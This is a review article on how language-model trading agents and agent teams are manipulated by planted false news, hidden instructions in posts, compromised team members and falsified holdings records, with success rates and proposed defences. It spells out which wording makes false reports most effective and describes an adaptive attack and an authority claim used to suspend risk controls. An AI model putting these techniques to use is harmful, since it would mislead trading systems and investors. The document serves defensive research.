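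Good news worked better than bad news in a second set of tests, which used invented corporate and economic events. A report of higher earnings than expected changed 71 percent of decisions, and a report of lower earnings changed 22 percent. The reason may again be that an agent with no position can buy on good news but has nothing to sell on bad news. The invented events changed 543 decisions in total, 474 of them to the action the attacker wanted. In most of the others, bad news cancelled a purchase without causing a sale.

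### The effect of wording

Small changes in wording could stop a false report from working. One report about a chief executive's arrest changed the trader's decision every time, but never did so once the researchers removed either the words suggesting an official source or the words suggesting urgency. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced the attacks' success by 60 to 80 percent across the reports they tested. The length of a report made little difference.

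Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself, but their evidence is thin. They tested each report on a single stock and ran each wording five times at a temperature that produces almost no variation, so the fall from 100 percent to zero reflects little more than one decision. They also changed the claim slightly, because one of the phrases they removed mentioned a trading halt, which is itself news.

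Lu and Zhang found no such effect in their forecasters. Identical articles moved the estimates by about 21 percentage points whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent takes into account who a claim is attributed to, while a forecaster ignores it. The studies also used different models, and a publisher's name on a 400-word article may matter less than an official source named in a 30-word post.

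False reports about a company other than the one being traded changed the agent's decision only 7 percent of the time. Most of those changes involved related businesses, such as when a report about another technology company affected a decision on Nvidia. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each company, which takes little effort.

### Fifteen successes out of fifteen

Two of the 25 false items changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One was about an arrested chief executive, and the other was about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Each item succeeded in all 150 attempts, but Wang and Saxena count each stock once because the ten runs on a stock are nearly identical.

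If an item works on a share $p$ of all stocks, the chance that it works on 15 independently chosen ones is $p^{15}$. The lower end of a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 2.5 percent:

$$p^{15} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/15} \approx 0.78.$$

The interval therefore runs from 78 to 100 percent. Treating all 150 runs as independent would have given a lower limit of 97.6 percent, which is far too high.

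The lower limit of 78 percent is somewhat too high, because these were the two best items out of 25. A standard correction for choosing among 25 items divides 0.025 by 25, which reduces the limit to about 63 percent. The calculation also assumes that the stocks are a random sample, but the researchers chose them and tested them on a single date. They later reran both items with and without the company's name, and every attempt succeeded again. The reruns make an error in the test set-up less likely, but they don't show whether the items would work on other stocks or dates.

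### Stronger models and flagged items

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest attacks on two more capable OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each:

| Model | False fact (two items) | Market mood | Indicator panel | Agreeing sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

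GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same average but different weaknesses. According to the researchers, GPT-4o rejected the false panels and the made-up sources because they contradicted the real indicators in its prompt. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the report of an arrest, so that attack still worked. GPT-5 did not act on the two false facts for Apple and Microsoft, where it would have waited without them. On the other three stocks, however, they changed between 33 and 100 percent of its decisions.

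These percentages come from few cases. The fall from 20 percent to zero for indicator panels represents one stock out of five. GPT-5 doesn't allow users to lower its temperature, so the researchers took the majority of three answers as its normal decision. Their control for random variation used GPT-4o-mini, so some of GPT-5's changes could be due to chance.

In these tests and most of the others, the false item came at the end of the news under a marker that identified it as adversarial. A model could use the marker to discount the item. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took 12 of their strongest invented events and showed them to four models in two ways, for Apple, Tesla and Nvidia:

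| Model | Flagged item at the end | Unmarked item as the first headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune to false news when a marker flagged it, but not when the marker was removed. The item's position changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the marker alone. Choosing a model based on the flagged test would still have been a serious mistake, since false news outside the test carries no warning. The rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 also come from flagged items and may therefore be too low.

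### Later models and real hoaxes

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and received recent prices, its position and at most one headline. The false headline said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounts.

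DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77 percent. When they sold, they almost always sold the entire position. They did so even though the headline gave no source, which suggests that these models do not need the attribution that GPT-4o-mini seemed to require. However, the mention of a regulator may have served the same purpose.

A similar rumour of an SEC investigation had changed only 29 percent of the GPT-4o-mini agent's decisions. The newer models are not necessarily more easily misled, because they held shares they could sell, while the earlier agent had none, and the prompts were different.

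The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. They adapted them slightly and told the models where each had appeared:

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False press release about the technology company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet from a hacked account, 2013 | almost never | 99% | 96% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | almost never | 99% | 90% |
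| False tweet in the name of the drug maker Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. Its responses to the press release were less cautious. Resistance to one kind of false news therefore doesn't predict resistance to another, even in the same model.

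Famous hoaxes are flawed tests because a model may remember them, which would not help it against a new one. Gemini appears to have remembered the Associated Press tweet, which originally named Barack Obama. With his name included, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions, and most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. With "the President" in place of his name, it sold in 96 percent.

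### From a changed decision to a gain or loss

To estimate the financial effect, Wang and Saxena let the GPT-4o-mini agent trade six stocks at historical prices for two months. For each stock, the agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A single false news item made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 higher after false good news and $125 higher after false bad news.

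A repeated campaign had larger effects. The table shows how much more or less the account held at the end than it would have without the attack:

| Stock | Repeated good news | Repeated bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **−$309** |

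False good news made the agent buy 16,000 to 17,000 dollars' worth of shares at a time, about 80 percent of what it could afford with borrowed money. Most of these stocks then rose, so it usually made money. Much of the average gain came from Micron, and without it the average would be 590 dollars. False bad news made the agent sell or stay out of the market, which cost it money on three stocks, left it better off on two and made no difference on Microsoft. These effects depended on how prices moved after the agent's decisions, so they would probably have been reversed in a falling market.

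Even victims who made money took risks that the agent's strategy would have avoided. Repeated good news increased the account's largest fall from a previous peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and by more than 15 points for Apple and Microsoft. Such a campaign would be hard to sustain in reality, because a company would soon deny, for example, that its chief executive was under arrest. Nothing in the backtest contradicts the false reports.

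### TradeTrap

*TradeTrap* measured returns instead of changed decisions. It tested adaptive agents, in which the language model decides which tools to use and when, and procedural agents, which follow a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. The agents started with 5,000 dollars and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks for one month. The test ignored trading costs.

The adaptive agent earned 7.81 percent without news and 11.59 percent with genuine news. When the researchers added coordinated false stories about crises and breakthroughs, it earned 5.26 percent. In this month, at least, the agent did better with no news than with false stories mixed in. It also took larger risks whenever it had news, true or false. Its largest holding reached almost 80 percent of the portfolio with genuine news, compared with 39 percent without news.

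The procedural agent earned 5.83 percent with false news, and its portfolio never fell more than 1 percent below its peak. *TradeTrap* interprets this as a sign that the agent's fixed sequence partly protected it. But the agent earned only about 1 percent without an attack in the paper's other tests, so 5.83 percent may not be close to its normal return. The agent also invested only 27 percent of its capital on average, which would limit its losses from any cause.

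*TradeTrap* also reports a "prompt injection" that lowered the adaptive agent's return from 7.81 to 0.89 percent. This is consistent with the 14 percent success rate for planted instructions because the two attacks require different access. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only add text to the news, while the attacker in *TradeTrap* rewrites the prompts that define the agent's task and so must already have broken into the system.

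The worst loss came from another attack inside the system, which falsified the agent's record of its holdings. The procedural agent's record always showed that it owned shares, so it kept selling. It built up a large short position in a rising market and lost 61 percent. The same kind of attack made the adaptive agent's record show no shares, so it kept buying, and its return rose to 9.83 percent. A fixed procedure offers little protection when the agent's records are wrong. The remedy is to check them against the broker's records, which doesn't involve judging news.

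### AutoRedTrader

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that makes subtle changes to real news. A language model alters a number, a date, a cause or the tone of a story, and may then rewrite the story in another style. The attacker keeps only versions that stay close to the original and are hard for a detector to identify as false. The target is an agent with a memory thatchooses whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin after searching a collection of true and false news.

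The attack learns from its successes. Each type of change $s$ has the weight

$$w_s = 1 + \alpha h_s,$$

where $h_s$ is the number of times it has already altered the agent's decision and $\alpha$ controls how strongly past success counts. The attacker picks each type with a probability proportional to its weight. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and changing numbers has worked four times while changing dates has never worked, the attacker is three times as likely to change a number next.

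Over 60 days in March and April 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67 percent). False items made up 69 percent of the news the agent retrieved. The attacker could also add text to the agent's system prompt to encourage habits such as overconfidence, but an outsider would not normally have that access. Without it, the attack still changed 14 decisions.

The attack reduced the agent's return only slightly, from 23.50 to 22.27 percent. Three general-purpose methods, which the researchers adapted for comparison, changed 9 to 13 decisions but raised the return to 40 to 53 percent. As in the backtest by Wang and Saxena, the number of changed decisions was a poor guide to the money lost.

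Several differences could explain why the success rate is 27 percent here and 62 percent in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Liu, Yu and colleagues keep their false stories close to real ones, while Wang and Saxena's most successful items are dramatic inventions. The Bitcoin agent also reads genuine news alongside the false news and must retrieve a false item before being misled by it. One rate covers a single asset on 60 successive days, while the other covers 15 stocks with many repetitions on one date. No one has tested both attacks on the same agent, so the figures are not enough to determine which attack is stronger or which agent is safer.

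### Why a filter that reads only the text is limited

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that blocks news items that look false cannot work reliably for breaking news. A true report of an arrest and an invented one can have the same words, structure and tone, so the text does not show whether the arrest happened.

The argument has a simple statistical form. Let $D(x) = 1$ mean that the filter blocks text $x$. For any such filter,

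$$P(D=1 \mid \text{false}) - P(D=1 \mid \text{true}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P(x \mid \text{false}) - P(x \mid \text{true})\right|.$$

The right-hand side measures how much false and true reports differ as texts. If they do not differ at all, the filter blocks true reports as often as false ones. For example, a filter that looks only for urgent language combined with an official source, and blocks every report that has both, might stop 90 percent of false reports and 80 percent of true ones.

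Wang and Saxena did not measure how much real and false reports differ across a large collection of news. Their evidence is that the words that made a false report effective also appear in genuine ones. Lu and Zhang found that a text-only filter can work very well against a careless attacker. Their machine-written articles used unusually predictable wording, and a filter based on predictability removed all of them while blocking 5 percent of genuine news. When the attacker made the wording less predictable, the filter caught only 31 percent of the articles. The articles it missed still pushed 67 percent of eligible forecasts over the 50 percent mark. A 30-word post would give such a filter much less text to measure than a full article.

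The argument applies only to filters that judge an item by its text alone, not to defences that compare it with other evidence. For example, GPT-4o rejected false indicator panels that appeared in the same prompt as the real indicators. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving the Bitcoin agent a summary of recent price movements and of what had followed similar periods. The attack then changed 11 of 60 decisions instead of 16. That is a small difference in a small sample, and price history is limited as evidence because genuine breaking news also reports something that past prices do not yet reflect.

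### Checking sources and limiting positions

Wang and Saxena propose, but did not test, a rule that agents act only on claims the company has signed or officially filed. The rule would stop an agent from trading on an anonymous post about an arrest, but also on true reports that the company has not yet confirmed.

A simple list of trusted publishers is much weaker than a signature. Lu and Zhang limited their forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive, and articles from unknown websites then had no measurable effect. But when the attacker relabelled the same articles with trusted names, 77 percent of eligible forecasts crossed the 50 percent mark, about as many as without the defence. Even checking that a label is genuine has limits. Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes, which had come from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, and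 they think a check of the source label would probably have passed all four.

With independent corroboration, the agent acts only after a second source confirms the news. The sources must be independent, because an attacker with several accounts can easily corroborate their own false story. Lu and Zhang tested a related method that makes a separate forecast from each article and takes the median. With one false article, the method reduced the share of forecasts that crossed the mark to 18 percent, about the level of random variation. With five, the share was 52 percent, because the false articles outnumbered the genuine ones and determined the median.

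Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the feed for Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia, and one false report still changed every decision. The extra headlines were about the wider economy, so none of them contradicted the false report. The experiment did not test how an agent would respond to a denial of the report.

Wang and Saxena measured corroboration in a simulated market with 400 agents, where it eliminated the effect of a false headline. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because no second source confirms the headline and every agent follows the corroboration rule. It shows the value of corroboration when it works, but doesn't measure how often a real system would recognise false agreement between sources.

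Position limits can reduce losses from false news without anyone having to decide whether the news is true. Wang and Saxena suggest setting the limit according to how well other evidence supports the claim. Suppose the agent in their backtest could spend no more than $2,000 based on one unconfirmed report. If the share price then fell 5 percent, the agent would lose $100, compared with $800 on a $16,000 purchase. It would also earn only an eighth as much when an unconfirmed report was true.

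*Fake News, Real Crashes* does not test such a limit on a single agent. It tests only one of its five proposed defences, in which several analyst models report to an aggregator before the trader decides. The simulated market provides some evidence on fixed limits, which capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 percent of a full position. In simulations based on the decisions of Luna and the other two models, these limits reduced the average price fall after the false headline from 9.6 to 3.6 percent. The price still fell by at least 5 percent in 6 percent of runs, because many agents had sold before any of them reached the loss limit.

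## Experiments on teams and populations of language-model traders

A trading system can divide its work among several language models, so that some examine a report before another trades on it. The examining models might filter out a false report, or they might repeat it until the trading model accepts it as fact. Both outcomes occurred in experiments published in 2026. Related experiments test whether separate traders that read the same feed would all act on a false item at once.

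### How a team reaches a decision

TradingAgents, a framework that several of these experiments build on, imitates a trading firm. Four analysts each study one kind of information: company fundamentals, public sentiment, news or technical indicators. Two researchers debate the analysts' reports, one arguing for buying and the other for selling. A trader turns the debate into a proposed order, which risk managers approve or reject.

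Designers can connect the members in other ways. In a chain, each member passes its conclusion to the next. In a centralised team, one member reads all the reports and decides. Members can also take a majority vote, or read each other's reports and revise their own.

Suppose two analysts forecast a rise of 1 percent and a third, misled by a false story, forecasts a fall of 4 percent. The average forecast is a fall of about 0.7 percent, so a team that averages forecasts would sell, while a team that votes would buy by two to one. But if one of the honest analysts expected a small fall, the misled analyst's vote would give selling a majority. A language model that combines reports follows neither rule exactly, so researchers have to test how much weight it gives each report.

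### A month of hostile posts about Apple

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who can only publish social-media posts. The basic trading team has three analysts, which read social media, fundamentals and news. A coordinator combines their reports, a risk controller applies limits, and an executor places the order. The language model is GPT-4o-mini.

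The researchers measured the strength of the attack by the posts that the social analyst actually reads. If it reads the $k$ highest-ranked posts at each of $T$ decision times, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of false posts, the poisoned share is

$$p_{\text{poison}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|\text{Top}_k(t) \cap \mathcal{P}|}{k}.$$

If six of the 20 posts an analyst reads each day are false, the poisoned share is 30 percent. Sua and colleagues adjusted the number of false posts to reach each target share. They did not model how the false posts would get into the top $k$ posts, which could be the hardest part of a real attack on a company as widely discussed as Apple.

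The belief shift is the average change that the attack causes in a team member's forecasts. If the member forecasts $f_{i,t}$ for asset $i$ at time $t$ without the attack and $f'_{i,t}$ with it, the belief shift over $N$ assets is

$$\text{BSS} = \frac{\sum_{i,t}\left(f'_{i,t} - f_{i,t}\right)}{TN}.$$

A negative value means the forecasts became more pessimistic. Shifts in opposite directions cancel, so an attack that made forecasts erratic without changing their average would score zero.

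One attacker posted optimistic and pessimistic messages at random, and the team's return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. The other posted only strongly pessimistic messages. As the poisoned share rose from 15 to 75 percent, the social analyst's belief shift grew from −0.78 to −1.41 and the coordinator's from −0.41 to −0.59. The team's return fell by 0.6 percentage points at a poisoned share of 15 percent, 3.2 at 30 percent and 4.4 at 75 percent.

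The coordinator's forecasts moved 42 to 53 percent as far as the social analyst's. If all the forecasts use the same scale, a simple average of three reports would have moved a third as far, because only one report changed. The coordinator therefore reduced the attack's effect but gave the misled analyst more than equal weight.

These tests cover a single stock, Apple, from 1 November to 1 December 2021. Its price rose by about a tenth, from roughly $149 to $165, so an attack that kept the team out of the market was almost certain to cost it money. In a falling month, the same posts might have saved it money. Sua and colleagues argue that more stocks and months would mainly reduce statistical uncertainty without changing how false signals spread, though they expect that a long bear market could produce different effects. Their argument may be true of belief shifts, but the financial results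 depend on which way the price moves.

### One agent, one coordinator or several

Sua and colleagues repeated the pessimistic attack on a single agent that reads everything itself and on three teams with more coordinators. In one team, two coordinators read all the analysts' reports and exchange views before the team combines their conclusions. In the bull–bear team, one coordinator looks only for reasons to buy and the other only for reasons to sell. In the triangulation team, each of three coordinators compares a different pair of analysts.

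| Design | Final belief shift, 15% poisoned | Final belief shift, 75% poisoned | Change in return, 15% poisoned (points) | Change in return, 75% poisoned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 | −1.39 | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Bull–bear | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Triangulation | −0.31 | −0.40 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

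The single agent's loss was about half of what Apple's shares gained that month. The teams with several coordinators lost much less, though not all of them resisted the false signal. The bull–bear team's final forecast shifted as far as the one-coordinator team's. At a poisoned share of 75 percent, it also shifted further (−0.59) than the forecasts of its two specialists (−0.21 and −0.08), so combining their views amplified the attack. This team may have lost less because it held fewer shares to begin with, but the paper reports only differences between attacked and unattacked runs, so readers cannot check this explanation.

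The triangulation team's resistance has a simpler explanation. One of its three coordinators compares only news and fundamentals, so it received none of the false posts, and its forecast hardly moved. At the highest dose, a plain average of the three coordinators' shifts would be −0.47, close to the team's actual −0.40. Most of the protection therefore came from that one coordinator. An attacker who planted false news as well as false posts would reach all three.

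The paper's abstract emphasises falls in the Sharpe ratio, which reached about 6 for the team with one coordinator. An annualised Sharpe ratio based on about 22 trading days is very unstable, with a standard error of more than 3. The ratio can also rise when a trader earns less. Under the same attack, TradingAgents' return fell by about 2 points, but its Sharpe ratio rose by 1.2 to 7.8 because it took less risk. Sua and colleagues interpret the higher ratio as a sign of caution, not higher profits.

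They repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and report the same ranking of designs, but this is only partly true for returns. At a poisoned share of 75 percent, the team with one coordinator lost 6.1 points and the single agent lost 4.7. The other three teams never lost more than 2.1 points, so adding analysts under one coordinator seems less reliable as a defence than adding coordinators.

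### Outside data and compromised members

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, compared an outside attacker, who plants material in web sources, with one who can tamper with a team member's prompt. They tested four roles with GPT-4.1 on 61 days of trading in Bitcoin, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple from January to March 2026. The model's training data ends before this period, so it could not have learned these prices in training.

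An attack counted as successful only if the team took the attacker's chosen action on a day when it would otherwise have done something else. This test is stricter than the one Wang and Saxena used with their single agent, which counted any changed decision.

| Member attacked | Method | Attacker | Forced sales | Forced purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, 10% of items | Outside | 21.8% | 19.1% |
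| Social-media analyst | Hidden instructions, 10% of items | Outside | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Argues for the attacker's side whatever the evidence | Inside | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Reverses the analysts' conclusion | Inside | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Message claiming authority to suspend risk controls | Inside | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The risk manager makes the final decision in this team, so no later agent can correct its mistakes. The trader's proposals still have to pass the risk manager, which may explain why attacks on the trader succeeded so much less often. Na and colleagues warn against ranking the roles by these figures, because each role faced a different attack. Still, attacks from inside the team were much more effective than attacks from outside. Making 80 percent of the articles false raised forced purchases to only 30.6 percent.

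The financial effects were small and did not correspond to the attacks' success rates. Each attempt changed at most one day's decision in a $100,000 backtest, and its effect was measured on the final account. Attacks on the risk manager succeeded 97 percent of the time but reduced the victim's account by an average of $43 per attempt. Corrupting a researcher agent reduced it by $60 and hidden instructions by $30, while false articles increased it by $4 and attacks on the trader increased it by $40.

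For every attack except the one on the trader, the median successful attempt had no effect on the account. The backtest invests all the money in an asset when it buys and never sells short, so a sell order does nothing when the account holds only cash, and a buy order does nothing when the account is already fully invested.

### When one false vote is enough

In a second experiment, Na and colleagues tested four teams that had the same three analysts (market, social media and news) but were connected differently. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded with GPT-4.1.

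| Team | False news, forced sales | False news, forced purchases | Compromised market analyst, forced sales | Compromised market analyst, forced purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Revision after reading other reports | 1.7% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 45.1% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 24.0% | 57.8% |
| Central decision | 5.6% | 23.6% | 55.7% | 61.6% |

Voting almost completely prevented forced sales but was the weakest defence against purchases prompted by false news. On 44.6 percent of the days when such an attack was possible, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so misleading one of the three analysts was enough for a majority. When the attacker misled two, the attack's success rate rose to 68.7 percent.

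The best design also depended on the model. When analysts could revise their reports, false news prompted the GPT-4.1 team to buy in 14.2 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the four teams. With Qwen3-235B, the same design had the highest rate, at 85.4 percent. The Qwen figure is based on 48 cases, because on most days the team would have bought without the false news.

Na and colleagues propose a score for how much of a false signal survives. It equals $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of stages that combine reports before the final decision, and zero for a team that votes. The score's correlation with the average success rates of the four designs was 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. But each correlation used four points, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across 240 test runs, the correlation was only 0.18.

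Teams resisted attacks better than a single agent in this study. Attempts to force a purchase succeeded 70 percent of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and 29 to 48 percent against teams. With Qwen, the rates were 88 percent for a single agent and 60 to 82 percent for teams.

A sustained attack hurt the most profitable team most. Without an attack, the voting team with GPT-4.1 beat buying and holding each asset by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Attacks meant to force purchases cut this advantage to about zero, whether they used false news or hidden instructions. The centrally run team lost 4.0 points to false news and 1.5 to hidden instructions.

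The voting team's normal caution probably explains both its profit and its loss. Each account started in cash, and the team chose to buy in only 11 of 305 decisions, so it probably did well by holding cash while prices fell. Forcing it to buy early would leave it with roughly a buy-and-hold return. Its near-perfect resistance to forced sales is also less impressive because its analysts rarely agreed on any trade.

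### A chain, an aggregator and a debate

Wang and Saxena gave three teams the five kinds of false information they had used in their single-agent tests. The first team is a chain in which a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In the second, three analysts report to a central aggregator, which passes a summary to the trader. In the third, three analysts debate over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion. All the traders follow the same policy as the single agent.

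Each team faced one text of each kind on eight stocks, with five repetitions. An attack counted as successful if the action changed. The single agent's rate of 75 percent is higher than the 62 percent in the main study because the stocks, texts and scoring differ.

| False information | One agent | Chain | Central aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
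| Market mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Indicator panel | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Agreeing sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **All** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |
| **All, scored against each team's own decision** | – | **31%** | **10%** | **84%** |

The first six rows compare each team's decision under attack with what the single agent would have done without one. This can misjudge a team that normally behaves differently. Suppose the single agent would buy a stock but the debating team would wait. If false news makes the debating team buy, its decision matches the single agent's, and the test records no effect. Wang and Saxena therefore worked out what each team would have done without the false news and rescored the same 200 attacks per team against that baseline. The aggregator's result barely changed, while the debate looked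 worse.

The new scores still do not rule out passivity, because a team that never trades would get a perfect score. Wang and Saxena checked for passivity by counting trades without an attack. The aggregator team and the single agent each traded one of the eight stocks, so the team was not obviously more passive. The researchers acknowledge that a single trade is weak evidence.

None of the teams removed the false story. Its main words reappeared in an intermediate member's output in every run, even when the attack failed. The successful teams blocked it at the last step, when the trader read a cautious summary and decided not to act. Wang and Saxena think the debate had the opposite effect because three analysts repeating the story looked like agreement.

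That explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The trader in the debating team read the full discussion, while the trader in the aggregator team read a summary. Giving the first trader a summary of the debate would show whether the discussion itself caused the harm. The researchers did test adding a claim that analysts had reached a consensus. This raised the attack's success rate from 97 to 100 percent against the debate and from 83 to 100 percent against the single agent, so the weakness was not specific to debates.

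### Why the same design can pass one test and fail another

A central decision-maker appears to be the best design in Wang and Saxena's experiment and often the worst in that of Na and colleagues. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the attacks. Attacks on Na and colleagues' central team succeeded most often, in 55.7 and 61.6 percent of cases, when the attacker had rewritten an analyst's instructions. False news alone forced a sale in 5.6 percent of cases and a purchase in 23.6 percent, closer to the 9 percent that Wang and Saxena found. Wang and Saxena's team also has an extra stage, in which the trader applies its own trading rules after reading the aggregator's summary.

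"Debate" also means different things in these studies. TradingAgents assigns one researcher to argue for buying and another to argue for selling, so one of them has to oppose the false story. Wang and Saxena's analysts have no assigned sides and can all come to accept it. Assigning sides does not protect against a corrupted researcher, though, as the success rates of 42 and 53 percent in the role experiment show.

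Na and colleagues conclude that no architecture is inherently robust, and the other two studies are consistent with this. An aggregator is most likely to help when the attacker cannot reach at least one of its sources. Analysts who read the same poisoned feed do not provide independent evidence, even if they have different job titles. None of the three studies tested an attacker who repeatedly adjusted the false content to defeat a particular team's aggregator, so the low success rates may not hold against such an attacker.

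### Separate traders with the same information

Economists say traders "herd" when they copy others instead of following their own information, which can be rational. Suppose each trader privately receives a hint that is right 70 percent of the time, and the first two traders buy. A third trader whose own hint favours selling can infer that the first two received hints to buy. With two hints for buying and one against, buying still has a 70 percent chance of being right. Later traders can reason the same way, so they may all buy even if the first two hints were wrong.

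Language models seem fairly resistant to copying other traders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on private information instead of market trends, although some variations of the experiment led them to herd. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave half of its simulated traders a tendency to follow the crowd. With Qwen, these traders switched to the majority's trading style earlier and on weaker evidence. The instruction had little effect with the other models tested.

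Resistance to copying does not prevent traders from making the same mistake. If a thousand agents each rely on their own reading of the news, and the news contains the same false report, they can all sell without observing one another. Suppose each of $n$ agents sells with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the share that sells is

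$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right)}.$$

If an attack makes each of 1,000 independent agents sell with probability $p = 0.5$, the share that sells has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so it is nearly always close to half. If the agents' decisions have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 35 points, and sometimes almost all the agents sell. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so tests on one agent at a time cannot measure this risk.

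Some evidence suggests that language models behave alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in experimental markets that often produce bubbles when people trade. The models' strategies varied less than people's, but prices stayed near the asset's true value and bubbles were small. The models knew that value, whereas a false report would mislead them about it.

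Traders that behave alike can make market prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders, traders who act at random and a market maker. As language models replaced the random traders, the average gap between the price and the asset's true value narrowed for all three model families tested. The paper notes that this benefit depends on the shared information being accurate. If the true value were 100 dollars and every agent believed a report that put it at 80, the same trading would push the price away from 100.

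The hoax tests in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* give a rough idea of how closely different models agree on false news. The three models that Wang and Saxena tested all sold in response to the false press release but disagreed about the hacked news-agency tweet and the false Pentagon report, on which only Luna held its shares. Traders that share one model could therefore all react the same way to a hoax, and using several models might split them. However, the models gave separate answers to set prompts, and the tests did not include trades by agents with different owners, prompts and data.

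Bad news does not always make agents sell. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that its agents bought the stocks with the best news but did not sell on bad headlines, and that they earned as much without headlines as with them. These agents read a licensed news feed, and in 2026 also regulatory filings, so they were not tested on invented reports of arrests or fraud. Their behaviour is still a reason not to assume that every news-reading agent would join a sell-off.

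### From similar orders to a market crash

Similar decisions by many agents cause a crash only if the agents hold enough shares, sell within a short time and find too few buyers at the current price. Wang and Saxena point out that models that sell when prices fall can worsen a crash, even one they did not start, and that models that ignore prices can start a crash but not amplify it.

In the simulated market, a false headline lowered the price by an average of 9.6 percent when traders had no position limits. This is evidence that such a fall is possible under the simulation's assumptions. The simulation does not estimate how likely such a fall is in a real market, because its designers chose the number of agents, their holdings and the other traders' willingness to buy.

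*Fake News, Real Crashes* also describes how a false post that many agents act on could set off stop-loss orders, inflate trading volume or distort a closing price. Wang and Saxena did not measure these effects or say how many agents it would take to cause them. Their single agent bought about $16,000 of shares after each false report of good news. A thousand identical agents would buy about $16 million. That is little compared with the billions of dollars of Apple shares traded each day, but it could easily move a small company's share price.

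Records of deployed agents could replace some of these assumptions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two fleets of agents over six months, from users' instructions to executed trades, and analyses herding and cascades. Public trading contests usually publish only profits and losses. To show that false news caused agents to trade together, researchers would also need to know which agents received the item, when each one traded, and how similar agents traded without it.

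## What incidents, code reviews and surveys show about real systems

False news and deceptive orders have moved real prices several times, but nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the deception. Price records show when and how far a market moved, but not which orders came from software or what information that software had received, so the role of algorithms is often uncertain.

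### The false Associated Press tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.93 percent in three minutes, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). This erased $136.5 billion of market value, but prices recovered about as fast as they had fallen.

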